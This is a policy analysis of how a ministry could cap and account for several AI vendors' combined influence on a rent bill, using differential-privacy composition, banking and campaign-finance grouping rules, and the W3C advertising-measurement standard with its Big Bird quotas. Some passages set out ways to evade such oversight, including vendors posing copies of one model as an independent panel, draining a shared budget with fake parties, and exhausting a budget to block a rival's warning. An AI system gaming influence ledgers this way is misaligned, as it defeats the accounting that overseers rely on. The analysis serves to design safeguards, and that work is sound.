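Similarity between models can affect people even when every institution chooses its own vendor. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the difference is legitimate, because competent recruiters would also agree that certain applicants didn't fit the job.

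### Advice from several AIs

People may take agreement between assistants as confirmation, so the number of apparent sources could matter in itself. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

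Three AIs improved accuracy over one in two of the three tasks, from about 71 to 74 per cent for income and from 64 to 68 per cent for dating. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. Agreement among the AIs had a larger effect on whether people changed their minds. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI majority's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

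| Task | All three agree | Two against one | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84 per cent | 44 per cent | 88 per cent | 74 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Reoffending | 56 per cent | 28 per cent | 67 per cent | 38 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Dating | 63 per cent | 35 per cent | 65 per cent | 42 per cent | 28 per cent |

A single AI got 54 per cent of such participants to switch in the income task, but that figure doesn't predict the effect of adding one more AI to the majority on a panel. Increasing the majority from three of five AIs to four raised switching by 44 percentage points, and increasing it to all five added another 14. In the reoffending task, the same steps added 17 and 29 points. The ministry would therefore have to measure the advisers' combined influence.

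Unanimity among the AIs made bad advice harder to resist. When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when one AI agreed with them.

The researchers didn't randomize when the AIs agreed, and unanimous advice was more accurate, so part of the extra switching was sensible. The AIs were also not independent. They were decision trees, simple prediction programs, trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote all their explanations. A vendor could similarly present three instances of one model as a panel, and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that copies could create an "artificial majority". If each instance had its own limit, the vendor would also get three times the budget.

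### Two legal tests for grouping

Regulators already have rules for treating separate parties as one. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, generally limits a bank's exposure to a borrower or a group of connected borrowers to 25 per cent of its core capital. Borrowers are connected if one controls the other, for example by holding more than half of its voting rights. They are also connected if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other, as when a supplier depends on a single customer. Banks must look for this second kind of link when their exposure to a borrower exceeds 5 per cent of core capital. A bank can count two borrowers separately if it shows its supervisor that one could survive the other's failure.

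US campaign finance law mainly uses control to decide whether several donors count as one. A political action committee, which collects donations and passes them on, can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. If the same company, union or other group sets up, finances, maintains or controls several committees, they are affiliated and share one limit. When it is unclear whether committees are affiliated, the Federal Election Commission considers evidence such as shared officers, shared funding and similar patterns of donations.

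The US also used to limit how much one person could give in total to all federal candidates, parties and committees. The limit was $123,200 for 2013 and 2014. In McCutcheon v. FEC in 2014, the Supreme Court struck down this overall limit by five votes to four but kept the limits on donations to each recipient. The lead opinion argued that other rules, including those on affiliated committees, already made it hard to evade the remaining limits. The dissenting justices replied that donors could still move millions of dollars through many committees.

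The AI counterpart of the total limit the court rejected would be a cap on one vendor's combined influence over all public bodies. The court's reasoning rests on American free speech law, so it doesn't settle whether other countries could adopt such a cap. The court also didn't stop regulators from grouping affiliated donors, and the lead opinion relied on their power to do so.

The banking test seems to suit AI vendors better, because it covers dependence without common ownership. The campaign finance test would probably treat two vendors as separate if their only tie is licensing the same base model, even though one faulty update could change both assistants' advice. Under an adapted banking test, they would share a limit if one party could change both assistants, or if a fault in one would probably appear in the other.

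To apply the control part, the ministry would need to know who owns each vendor, who supplies the weights and who writes the assistants' standing instructions. For the dependence part, it could give both assistants the same unpublished questions and check whether they share more errors than other vendors' models do. An unusually high match wouldn't identify the cause, but it would be a reason to demand records of the base models and training data. The ministry could then test a suspected cause, for instance by updating the base model in copies of both assistants and checking whether their advice changes in the same way. A vendor could rebut the connection by showing that its assistant still gives correct answers where the other one fails.

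The banking standard doesn't treat firms as connected just because a recession would hurt them all. Similarly, if training on the same internet data were enough to connect vendors, nearly all of them would count as one source. The ministry could group vendors that share a specific link and make a smaller allowance for general similarity, as in the formula of Bai and colleagues. Current studies don't provide a threshold for distinguishing a specific link from general similarity.

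The ministry could also copy the banks' 5 per cent rule and investigate only vendors that supply a substantial share of its advice. That would be risky if the minister used a small vendor's assistant to check a large vendor's answers, because either assistant could decide the bill, as in the coin example.

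## What is guaranteed when AI vendors keep separate budgets?

Even after the ministry has grouped linked vendors, each vendor can record only its own assistant's influence. Suppose three unconnected vendors each guarantee ε = 0.5 for everything their assistant writes to the ministry about the rent bill, and they never exchange data. The ministry can still add the three limits to get 1.5, so replacing all three assistants' messages can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 4.5. With eight vendors, the total is 4 and the factor is at most about 55. If the bill would otherwise have an even chance of passing, one vendor could raise that to at most 70 per cent, three to 89 per cent and eight to 99 per cent.

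### Adding up limits without coordination

The guarantees of older methods of protecting personal data don't add up in this way. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, examine k-anonymity, which groups records so that each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others on details such as age and postcode. In their example, two hospitals in one city separately publish anonymised patient lists. Alice's employer knows her age, where she lives and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in the first list and six in the second could be hers. AIDS is the only illness that appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each hospital applied k-anonymity correctly.

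Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two census databases. From each database they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately in groups of at least five. Comparing the two groups that contained a shared person revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of these people in the first database and about 60 per cent in the second. It narrowed the occupation to four possibilities or fewer for over 60 per cent in the first and about 95 per cent in the second. The test assumed that an attacker could find each person's group. Two stricter versions of k-anonymity did better but still exposed many people.

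Some limits on AI advice would fail in the same way. Suppose a rule requires every assistant to leave the minister at least four options. One vendor's assistant shortlists four versions of the rent bill and another's shortlists six, but only one version is on both lists. A minister who wants both assistants' approval has no choice left, although both vendors obeyed the rule.

Differential privacy avoids this problem. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a short proof. If several organisations draw their randomness independently, the probability of all their outputs together is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one person's data multiplies each organisation's probability by at most e^ε, where ε is that organisation's own, so the ε's add up in the product. No organisation needs to know what the others have published.

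Statistical agencies value this property because many other measures of privacy lack it. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), no known measure of absolute disclosure risk has it. An agency that uses such a measure might have to scrap a planned publication because it interacts with earlier ones, even if each looked safe on its own.

The sum for the rent bill comes from the chain argument behind group privacy, with one step for each vendor. Each limit has to hold whatever the other assistants write, as the coin-toss example shows. Advanced composition doesn't lower the sum, because the vendors' messages all affect one decision.

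The vendors also have to use the same protected unit, outcome and period. If three vendors each have a limit of 0.5, but one applies it to each of the ministry's 400 officials instead of the whole ministry, the total limit for the ministry is 201 instead of 1.5. The vendors don't need to share data, but someone has to give them a common definition of the unit, outcome and period.

### Going back and forth between systems

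Officials may use one assistant's answer to decide what to ask another, just as an analyst may use one private database's answer to decide what to ask another database. Vadhan and Wang (2021) proved in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* that switching between databases in this way doesn't raise the total privacy loss when δ is zero. In *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, Lyu (2022) extended the result to positive δ and to other versions of differential privacy. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) extends it to systems that take in new data as they run.

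The definition in *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) requires that the systems not communicate or interact with each other, but the analyst may carry an answer from one system to the next in the wording of a question.

One organisation's algorithm can take another's published output as an input. According to a theorem that Guerra-Balboa and colleagues cite, this doesn't raise the total either, as long as each algorithm meets its own limit whatever the earlier outputs were.

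All these theorems limit the total privacy loss, not what a single output reveals. Suppose one hospital publishes a noisy count with ε = 0.5, and a second hospital reprints it without consulting any patient records. The second hospital's ε is zero, but its publication reveals as much as the first hospital's. The total of 0.5 is correct, but a reader who relied only on the second hospital's ε would think its publication revealed nothing.

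### An unknown number of vendors

The ministry can add up the limits only if it knows how many vendors there are. Suppose parliament wants the total ε for the rent bill to be at most 2 and allows each vendor 0.1. The limits then add up to more than 2 if there are more than 20 vendors. A smaller allowance leaves room for more vendors, but with any fixed allowance above zero, the total will exceed 2 if there are enough of them.

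If each new vendor gets a smaller allowance, the total can stay below 2 for any number of vendors. The first vendor might get 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and so on, but the tenth would then get only 0.002. The allowances could shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th vendor, which would give the first vendor about 1.2, the tenth 0.012 and the hundredth 0.00012. Any schedule that keeps the total below 2 for any number of vendors must have allowances that approach zero. An allowance of 0.012 would let the tenth vendor's assistant move an evenly balanced decision by about 0.6 percentage points, so the schedule would strongly favour the vendors that arrived first.

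Each vendor also has to know its place in the schedule. If eight vendors all believed they were first and each used an allowance of 1, the total would be 8. A vendor's own records show its customers but not how many competitors reached the ministry before it.

A ministry that approves its suppliers could limit their combined budget to 2 by approving at most eight and giving each a budget of 0.25. This limit wouldn't cover officials' private accounts or an AI assistant used by a consultancy. Applying it to a whole society would require someone to control which vendors could enter the market.

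A company could also enter the market several times under different names. *Attribution Level 1*, a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for measuring whether online advertisements lead to purchases, faces the same problem because it gives every website its own privacy budget. The draft warns that sites that can recognise the same visitor can combine what they learn, and the information they gain grows in proportion to the number of sites.

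### When other parties' results change the data

Separate budgets can fail in another way, even if the number of parties is known and none of them cooperate. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a study of the W3C standard, under which a browser records the advertisements a person has seen. When the person buys something, the shop's site asks the browser for an encrypted report. The browser deducts the report's privacy loss from that site's budget for each week in which a relevant advertisement appeared. A separate service then combines reports from many people and adds noise.

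Their theorems apply to any system in which several parties, called queriers, question a database and each has its own budget. At each step, new records may enter the database, and these may depend on the answers any querier has already received. Each querier then chooses its next question using only its own past answers, which rules out deliberate cooperation. The system answers if the querier's budget allows it and no shared limit blocks it. The theorems measure what a querier learns by comparing the probabilities of everything it sees with and without one particular record in the database.

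If there is only one querier with a budget of ε, these probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, even if its answers affect later data. With n other queriers who each have the same budget, the factor can reach at least

e^(ε + nε′)

for some ε′ greater than zero. In the proof's example,

ε′ = ln[(p + (1 − p)e^ε)/(pe^ε + 1 − p)], where p = ½e^(−ε/2)

Suppose ε = 0.5 and there are seven other queriers. The database starts with either no records or one. Each of the seven uses its whole budget on a noisy count of the records. Each count has a 39 per cent chance of exceeding one half if the record is missing and a 61 per cent chance if it is present. A new record enters the database for every count above one half.

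The eighth querier then uses its own budget on a noisy count. The count averages 2.7 without the original record and 5.3 with it, because the record adds one directly and also makes new records more likely. The noise is only large enough to hide a difference of one.

The eighth querier sees a count of at least 8 with probability 4.4 per cent if the record is missing and 15.6 per cent if it is present. A budget of 0.5 should have kept the second probability below 7.3 per cent. Here ε′ is about 0.11, so the true ε for the eighth querier is at least 1.26. With 100 other queriers, the true ε would be at least 11.3, but the eighth querier's ledger would still record 0.5.

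The guarantee holds for a single querier because, once its past answers are fixed, the two versions of the database differ by only one record. With several queriers, fixing the last querier's answers doesn't fix the others' answers, which may have changed many records.

The theorem describes the worst case, not how much advertisers learn in practice. Still, in a real market, data can easily depend on other parties' results. In W3C's example, one advertiser uses its results to improve its advertisements and wins customers from a competitor, which changes the competitor's data. Tholoniat and colleagues say that some earlier analyses, including a previous paper of their own, missed the problem because they assumed a single querier or a database that never changed.

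### When a shared limit leaks information

Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets can also make the separate guarantees fail. In their other theorem, Tholoniat and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the system refuse questions once the queriers together reach the shared limit. A refusal then reveals something about the other queriers' answers.

A small example adapted from the proof has eight queriers with budgets of 0.5 each and a shared limit of 3.5. The first seven each use 0.499 on a noisy count, and another 0.001 on a follow-up question only if the count is above one half. The eighth then asks a question that needs 0.0035. The system refuses this question if at least four of the others have asked a follow-up. That happens with probability 27 per cent if the record is missing and 73 per cent if it is present, so a refusal tells the eighth querier about as much as an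 answer with ε = 1, and it uses none of that querier's budget.

The theorem gives a loss of at least ε + nε′ here too, with a different ε′, once there are enough queriers. For ε = 0.5, the paper's condition requires at least 57 other queriers. The loss can keep growing with n only if the shared limit rises with the number of queriers, because that limit also bounds what all the queriers learn together.

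Under the W3C standard, the browser would leave out the data without notifying the site of a refusal. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that information can still leak, since the missing data change the noisy totals.

An influence budget with a shared limit could have a similar problem. If the other vendors' memos use up the limit, the eighth vendor's warning about a drafting error never reaches the minister. The other vendors have then affected the bill by blocking a competitor's warning, but a ledger that counts only the effect of their own memos on the minister would not record this.

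### Conditions for reliable separate budgets

Tholoniat and colleagues also prove that separate budgets are reliable under what they call the siloing assumption. This assumption requires that each querier's data depend only on its own past answers, and that a shared limit never block its questions because of what other queriers have learned. Both conditions hold, for example, if queriers have no users in common and each user's device keeps its own limits.

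The paper describes these conditions as "almost certainly unattainable in practice" for the web and advises against trying to engineer them, because removing shared limits would weaken users' privacy. W3C's draft reaches the same conclusion, but not independently, since Benjamin Case of Meta and Martin Thomson of Mozilla co-wrote the paper and also edit the draft. The draft still treats separate budgets as its main protection. A single budget across all sites would avoid both failures, but it has to be so large to serve many sites that its guarantee offers little protection on its own.

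### One vendor's draft in another vendor's prompt

In a ministry, officials can easily break the siloing assumption by pasting one assistant's text into another's prompt. Suppose vendor A's assistant writes a paragraph for the rent bill. An official saves it in a shared file, and colleagues give the file to other vendors' assistants and save the resulting drafts in it too. In terms of the theorem about changing data, A's paragraph is the record, the file is the database, the other assistants are the queriers, and their drafts are the answers.

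The theorem applies directly to how much these drafts depend on A's paragraph. Suppose each assistant guarantees that changing one paragraph in its prompt changes the probability of any draft by a factor of at most e^0.5 (ε = 0.5). If seven assistants have added drafts to the file, the eighth assistant's draft could depend on A's paragraph with an ε of 1.26 or more. But a real assistant is unlikely to meet this guarantee. When an official asks it to tidy a paragraph, it should keep most of what the paragraph says, so its draft depends on the paragraph far more than ε = 0.5 allows.

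For the minister's decision, the theorem is only suggestive. It concerns how much information reaches a querier, whereas an influence budget concerns how much a vendor's messages affect the decision. A direct calculation is more useful. Suppose the minister reads one memo from vendor A and one from vendor B, and signs the bill with these probabilities:

| Memos in favour of the bill | Chance that the minister signs |
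|---|---|
| Neither | 20 per cent |
| Only one, from either vendor | 33 per cent |
| Both | 54 per cent |

If one memo stays fixed, changing the other multiplies the chance of either outcome by at most e^0.5, so both vendors meet a limit of 0.5. Suppose an official pastes A's memo into B's prompt, and B's assistant improves the wording but keeps the recommendation. A can now move the chance of signature from 20 to 54 per cent by changing its own memo, which corresponds to ε = 1. A's ledger still records 0.5, because it covers only the effect of A's memo with B's memo held fixed.

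The two limits also sum to 1, so the ministry's total is still correct, but the figure for A alone is wrong. If seven other vendors' assistants all repeated A's recommendation, A's influence could reach 4, the total for all eight vendors.

Even the sum can be wrong if B measures its influence too narrowly. B might run a swap test that gives two versions of its assistant the same prompts and compares the decisions. If both versions keep A's recommendation, the test shows no difference and B records an ε of zero. The ledgers then add up to 0.5, although A can still change the decision with ε = 1. Neither ledger records the influence A has on the minister through B's memo. The sum is reliable only if B's limit covers every memo its assistant could send, including ones the test prompts would never produce.

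A could instead measure the whole effect of its memo, including the part that passes through B. Its ledger would then correctly show 1. Adding B's 0.5 would give 1.5, which is safe but counts A's influence through B twice. A would also need to know what officials did with the memo after it left A's product, which its usage records don't show.

The ministry could keep the vendors separate for part of the work. Two teams could each draft the bill with a different vendor's assistant, using the same original papers, and neither would see the other's draft until both had finished. If the committee then compared the drafts without an assistant, A could influence the decision only through its own team's draft, so its ledger would no longer omit influence that passed through B. The officials could no longer ask one assistant to check the other's work. They would also need original papers that neither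 assistant had helped to write, which would be hard to find in a ministry that already uses both.

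## Who could keep a joint budget across vendors?

When officials paste one assistant's text into another, no one can tell from separate ledgers how far each vendor can move the rent bill. A joint budget avoids this problem because it limits the combined effect of all the vendors' messages, by whatever route. It needs an accountant to record how much of the budget each vendor has used and refuse further use when it runs out. No institution seems to have appointed one for AI advice. The closest precedent is a ledger that web browsers would keep for online advertising.

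### Four possible accountants

The ministry could keep the joint budget itself by sending all its AI use through a gateway, a server that logs every message and can block it. Alternatively, each official's device could keep a ledger, the vendors could set up a shared body, or parliament could give the task to a public authority.

| Accountant | What it could record | Whom it could stop | What would escape it | What it could reveal about staff |
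|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry, through a gateway | All AI messages on the ministry's network | Its officials and the vendors it buys from | Private phones, consultants' assistants | Every question each official asked |
| Each official's device | Use of any vendor on that device | The person using it | Her other devices, her colleagues' use | Little, if the ledger stays on the device |
| A body shared by vendors | Use of all its members' products | Its members' customers | Vendors outside the body, models that people run themselves | Which products an official uses, at work and at home |
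| A public authority | Whatever the law makes ministries and vendors report | Anyone the law covers | Unreported use | Potentially everything the other three hold |

The gateway fits an organisation-level limit best, because it covers all 400 officials and every vendor the ministry pays. But the minister who wants the bill finished would also control the limit. Its log could also show her that an official had asked an assistant whether one of her clauses was lawful. The ministry could log only the bill's name, the vendor and the amount charged to the budget, but then nobody could check later whether the charge was right.

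A ledger on each device suits a per-user limit. Suppose, though, that the ministry has a joint budget of ε = 1 for the rent bill. If the 400 laptops can't exchange information, each can allow only 0.0025. If they report to a common total, whoever keeps that total is the one tracking the joint budget.

A vendors' body could cover private accounts, which the gateway can't. But it would have to work out which accounts belong to officials, which means tracking people across companies. Its members would also set limits on their competitors, so they might choose rules that hurt newcomers.

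A public authority could compel vendors and ministries to report. But an authority that answered to the government could learn what judges and opposition politicians ask their AI assistants. It looks more promising to have each institution run its own gateway and send the totals to an independent authority, which would also inspect samples.

All four would have the same measurement problem. They could count messages, but they couldn't determine a message's ε from its text. They would have to charge each vendor an estimated amount, so the ledger's accuracy would depend on those estimates.

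### The browser as accountant

Under W3C's draft standard for measuring advertisements, each person's browser keeps track of their privacy budget. Unlike a ministry's gateway, the browser can calculate exactly how much to deduct, because a separate service adds a known amount of noise to the combined reports.

Each budget covers one week of advertisements. The week starts at a random hour in each browser, so any bias from exhausted budgets averages out across users. Since a report uses budget only for weeks with a relevant advertisement, a shop that knew how much budget remained could infer which advertisements the person had seen. When a budget runs out, the browser hides this by sending an encrypted report of zeros, which the shop cannot distinguish from any other report.

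The draft gives the protected person some control over the ledger. Browsers must let her switch the system off without websites noticing, and should let her review past reports. She can't reset a budget by deleting her browsing history, because the browser then blocks measurement for the rest of the week. A ministry could likewise let officials inspect their own entries but not reset them.

A browser still covers only part of a person's activity. Someone who uses one browser on her phone and another on her laptop has two separate budgets, and the draft doesn't require browsers to coordinate.

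### How fake websites can exhaust the budget

The standard also has a global budget shared by all websites. Any website can use the system, so an attacker can use up this budget to stop others from measuring anything.

Tholoniat and colleagues describe a malicious page that records advertisements for many fake shops and then redirects the visitor's browser through their websites, each of which requests a report. If every website has a budget of 0.5 and the global budget is 4, eight fake shops can exhaust it in one visit. Real shops then receive only zeros for that week's advertisements. An attacker could also spread the requests over many visits, which would be harder to notice.

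The simplest defences don't work well. A cap on the number of requests would penalise honest websites, because most advertisements never lead to a purchase and so use no budget. A cap on hourly budget use would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one. A cap on the budget used after each click would still let one popular website drain the budget over many clicks.

### Big Bird's quotas

Tholoniat and colleagues' own solution, Big Bird, relies on the fact that a person normally sees an advertisement on one website and later buys something on another. Big Bird gives each website that shows advertisements a quota, which limits the amount of the global budget that reports about its advertisements can use. A second quota limits the reports requested on each shop's website. Big Bird also limits how many websites can start using quotas after a single user action, such as a click, and the paper suggests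 a limit of two or three.

In the paper's example, a person sees advertisements for shoes on a news site in the first week and on a blog in the second, and buys a pair in the third. The shop and an advertising company each request a report with ε = 0.2. The purchase counts for 75 out of a maximum of 150, so each report uses a budget of 0.1, half of ε, for each week with a relevant advertisement. The table shows the balances for either of the first two weeks.

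| Budget or quota | At the start | After both reports |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The advertising company's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Global budget | 4 | 3.8 |
| Quota of the site that showed the advertisement | 2 | 1.8 |
| Quota of the shop's website | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The third week's budgets don't change, because the browser recorded no relevant advertisement that week. If any balance for a week is too low, the browser leaves out that week's data and deducts nothing for it.

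With these quotas, an attacker needs at least six shop websites to use up a global budget of 4, because five could use only 3.75. If each click can bring in at most two websites, the attacker needs at least three clicks from every person whose budget it wants to exhaust, and real visitors are more expensive to get than fake domain names.

### How well the quotas worked

Tholoniat and colleagues tested Big Bird with simulated attacks on real data from the advertising company Criteo, covering 1.4 million reconstructed devices. They set the budgets at 1 per website and 8 globally. When there was no attack, the typical error in advertisers' statistics was 5.2 per cent, with or without Big Bird.

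In another simulation, an attacker had 25 fake domains and the traffic of the ten busiest websites. The typical error rose to 48.5 per cent with only a global budget, compared with 5.5 per cent with Big Bird. An attacker that knew the remaining quotas on every device could still raise the error to 28.6 per cent, though the paper describes this as a worst case that real attackers are unlikely to reach.

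Increasing the number of fake domains from 5 to 100 made little difference. The ordinary attacker's error rose from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent, and the all-knowing attacker gained nothing beyond ten domains. The popularity of the websites mattered more, as the error fell from 29.0 to 10.9 per cent when the all-knowing attacker had the traffic of the 41st to 50th busiest websites instead of the top ten.

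The size of the quotas also affected the error. A quota of 0.5 for websites that show advertisements raised the error to 14.0 per cent even without an attack, because honest websites used up their quota. A quota of 5 let the attacker raise the error to about 20 per cent.

The results are encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks. The data come from one advertising company and probably understate how much of the budget many companies would use together. The simulation also renewed budgets daily instead of weekly. Big Bird doesn't protect websites that work with the attacker, even indirectly, because the attacker can exhaust those websites' quotas.

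### The standard's present status

The advertising standard is not yet final. According to Tholoniat and colleagues, it was in wide review in August 2026. Digiday, a trade publication, describes this stage as a chance for technical and industry feedback. The risk that attackers could exhaust the global budget had kept the standard out of wide review until the working group adopted Big Bird.

W3C's draft of 10 September 2026 includes the global budget, the quotas for websites that show advertisements, and a limit on how many websites can use the system after each user action. It has no separate quota for shops' websites. The draft charges every report to the website the person is visiting, even if an advertising company requested it, so the website's ordinary budget serves the same purpose. Browser makers choose the size of the budgets.

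The draft's editors work for Google, Meta and Mozilla. According to Digiday, critics who alleged conflicts of interest formally objected to the working group's charter, and W3C overruled them. A body set up by AI vendors would probably face the same complaint, and the complaint would be stronger if that body also kept the ledger.

### One budget for each analyst or one for all

A similar choice between separate and joint budgets arose in a system for sharing research data. *PSI (Ψ)* (Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers can explore sensitive datasets without seeing the raw records. Whoever deposits a dataset sets its total privacy budget, uses part of it to publish chosen statistics and reserves the rest for future analysts.

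Suppose the total privacy budget is ε = 1 and the published statistics use 0.4. Gaboardi and colleagues planned to give a separate budget of 0.6 to each analyst whose identity and employer the repository can check. This assumes that the analysts won't collude or create phony accounts. If ten of them pooled their results, the total privacy loss could reach 6.4. Analysts from the general public would all share one budget of 0.6. The total loss then can't exceed 1 whatever they do, but the first analyst could use up the whole share. Gaboardi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still consider the shared budget more suitable for highly sensitive data. They had not finished building either option when they wrote the paper.

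The assumption about collusion isn't enough for AI vendors, because one vendor's text can reach another's assistant without any agreement between them. This problem remains even though a ministry can identify its suppliers, which may make its situation seem closer to the first case.

### Who uses up the ministry's budget?

In advertising, an attacker that exhausts the budget only stops others from measuring, but in the ministry, a hostile vendor that did so would also influence the bill. Suppose the bill has an even chance of passing and the joint budget is 1. A vendor that used all of it could raise that chance to 82 per cent, and no other assistant could then advise on the bill. A cap of 0.25 per vendor would limit the first vendor to 61 per cent, but four vendors could still use up the budget and leave none for a fifth.

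A trivial tool could do the same damage by accident. Suppose the ministry uses an AI tool to put every draft into its house style. The tool could change any word in the bill, so under a worst-case limit it would count as much against the joint budget as a legal adviser would, even if it normally only moves commas. The ministry could reduce that amount by letting the tool change only fonts and spacing.

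AI agents that call other AI systems raise a problem like the chain of fake shops. An official might ask one assistant for a briefing and unknowingly set off requests to a dozen vendors. A version of Big Bird's cap could limit each official's request to two vendors. The gateway could enforce this limit on calls that pass through it, but not on calls a vendor's system makes on its own servers.

The ministry would need to reserve part of the budget for an important adviser, since capping the other vendors doesn't guarantee that anything will be left. It might reserve 0.4 for a legal assistant and 0.1 for urgent warnings, and let other vendors share the remaining 0.5. If the legal assistant then gave little advice, its share would go unused while officials waited for help from the other vendors. The ministry could release unused shares late in the process, but vendors would then have a reason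 to hold back their advice until the end.

Reserves also can't make a small budget useful. With only 0.1 in reserve, even a clear warning about a drafting error could barely raise the chance that staff catch it, and a very effective warning could exceed the whole budget.

### When the budget runs out

A ministry couldn't copy the browser's practice of hiding an exhausted budget behind a normal-looking report. An official who received a blank page from the assistant might conclude that it had found nothing wrong with the bill. The gateway would have to show her that the budget had run out, even though this would reveal something about how her colleagues had used it.

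The strictest response is to refuse all further AI advice on the bill, which keeps the limit intact but also blocks useful warnings. The ministry could still allow one narrow function, such as listing clause numbers for a lawyer to reread. A list of numbers leaves less room for steering than a memo, but it can still affect the bill, so the ministry would have to set aside some budget for it in advance.

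The minister could also authorise more use. If she can do this whenever she likes, the ledger records use without limiting it. The ledger might still be worth keeping if she had to report each increase to parliament and give a reason.

Human-only review is probably the best default for a bill like this one. Officials would finish it from the existing drafts without reading anything new from an assistant. Their work would not add to the total, by the rule about further processing, as long as they used no AI. The review wouldn't undo the influence of earlier memos, though, and the ministry would need enough people who can still draft a bill without AI.

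If human-only review starts when the budget runs out, a vendor can use up the budget quickly to trigger the review just before a rival reports a problem. The ministry could instead set the review date at the start and reserve some of the budget for each earlier stage.

### Records that institutions are already asked to keep

Institutions have less demanding options than a numerical ledger. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines published by AlgorithmWatch in June 2026, Helming and Marsh ask governments, parties and parliaments to record how chatbots influence their work. The guidelines apply when a chatbot's answers might affect a policy's goals, whose interests count most, which options people consider or how they justify a recommendation.

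For each piece of work, one person involved takes responsibility for how the chatbot is used, and another checks it. The responsible person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other ways of framing the issue she considered. If there is no record of the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes, the checker should send the work back. From time to time, the team also reviews a sample of its work for repeated framings and missing points of view.

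In the guidelines' invented example, an official preparing a brief on traffic congestion first lists the main interests and trade-offs without AI. Her manager can then compare this list with the final brief and ask whether each change came from her or the chatbot. This comparison roughly measures the chatbot's influence, and the rent bill team could do the same with very little effort. It wouldn't give an ε, because it covers only the answers the chatbot happened to give and the changes people noticed.

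The team review serves some of the purposes of a joint budget. Helming and Marsh warn that a chatbot can give several colleagues similar answers and so create a false impression of independent agreement. They advise treating such similarity as "shared influence". In the example, the review shows that most of the chatbot's answers begin by favouring congestion pricing, a pattern nobody could see from one brief.

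The guidelines cover fewer uses than a worst-case budget would. They may not apply to using a chatbot to copy data from documents into a table, although staff should still check the figures. A budget would have to cover this use, because a wrong rent figure in a table could change the bill.

The ministry could combine these records with the gateway's log by labelling both with the name of the bill. The checker could then see whether a vendor that appears constantly in the log is missing from the written account. She would also see which colleagues rely on the assistant most. If the ministry used that information in staff appraisals, officials would have a reason to write less in the record and use their own phones.
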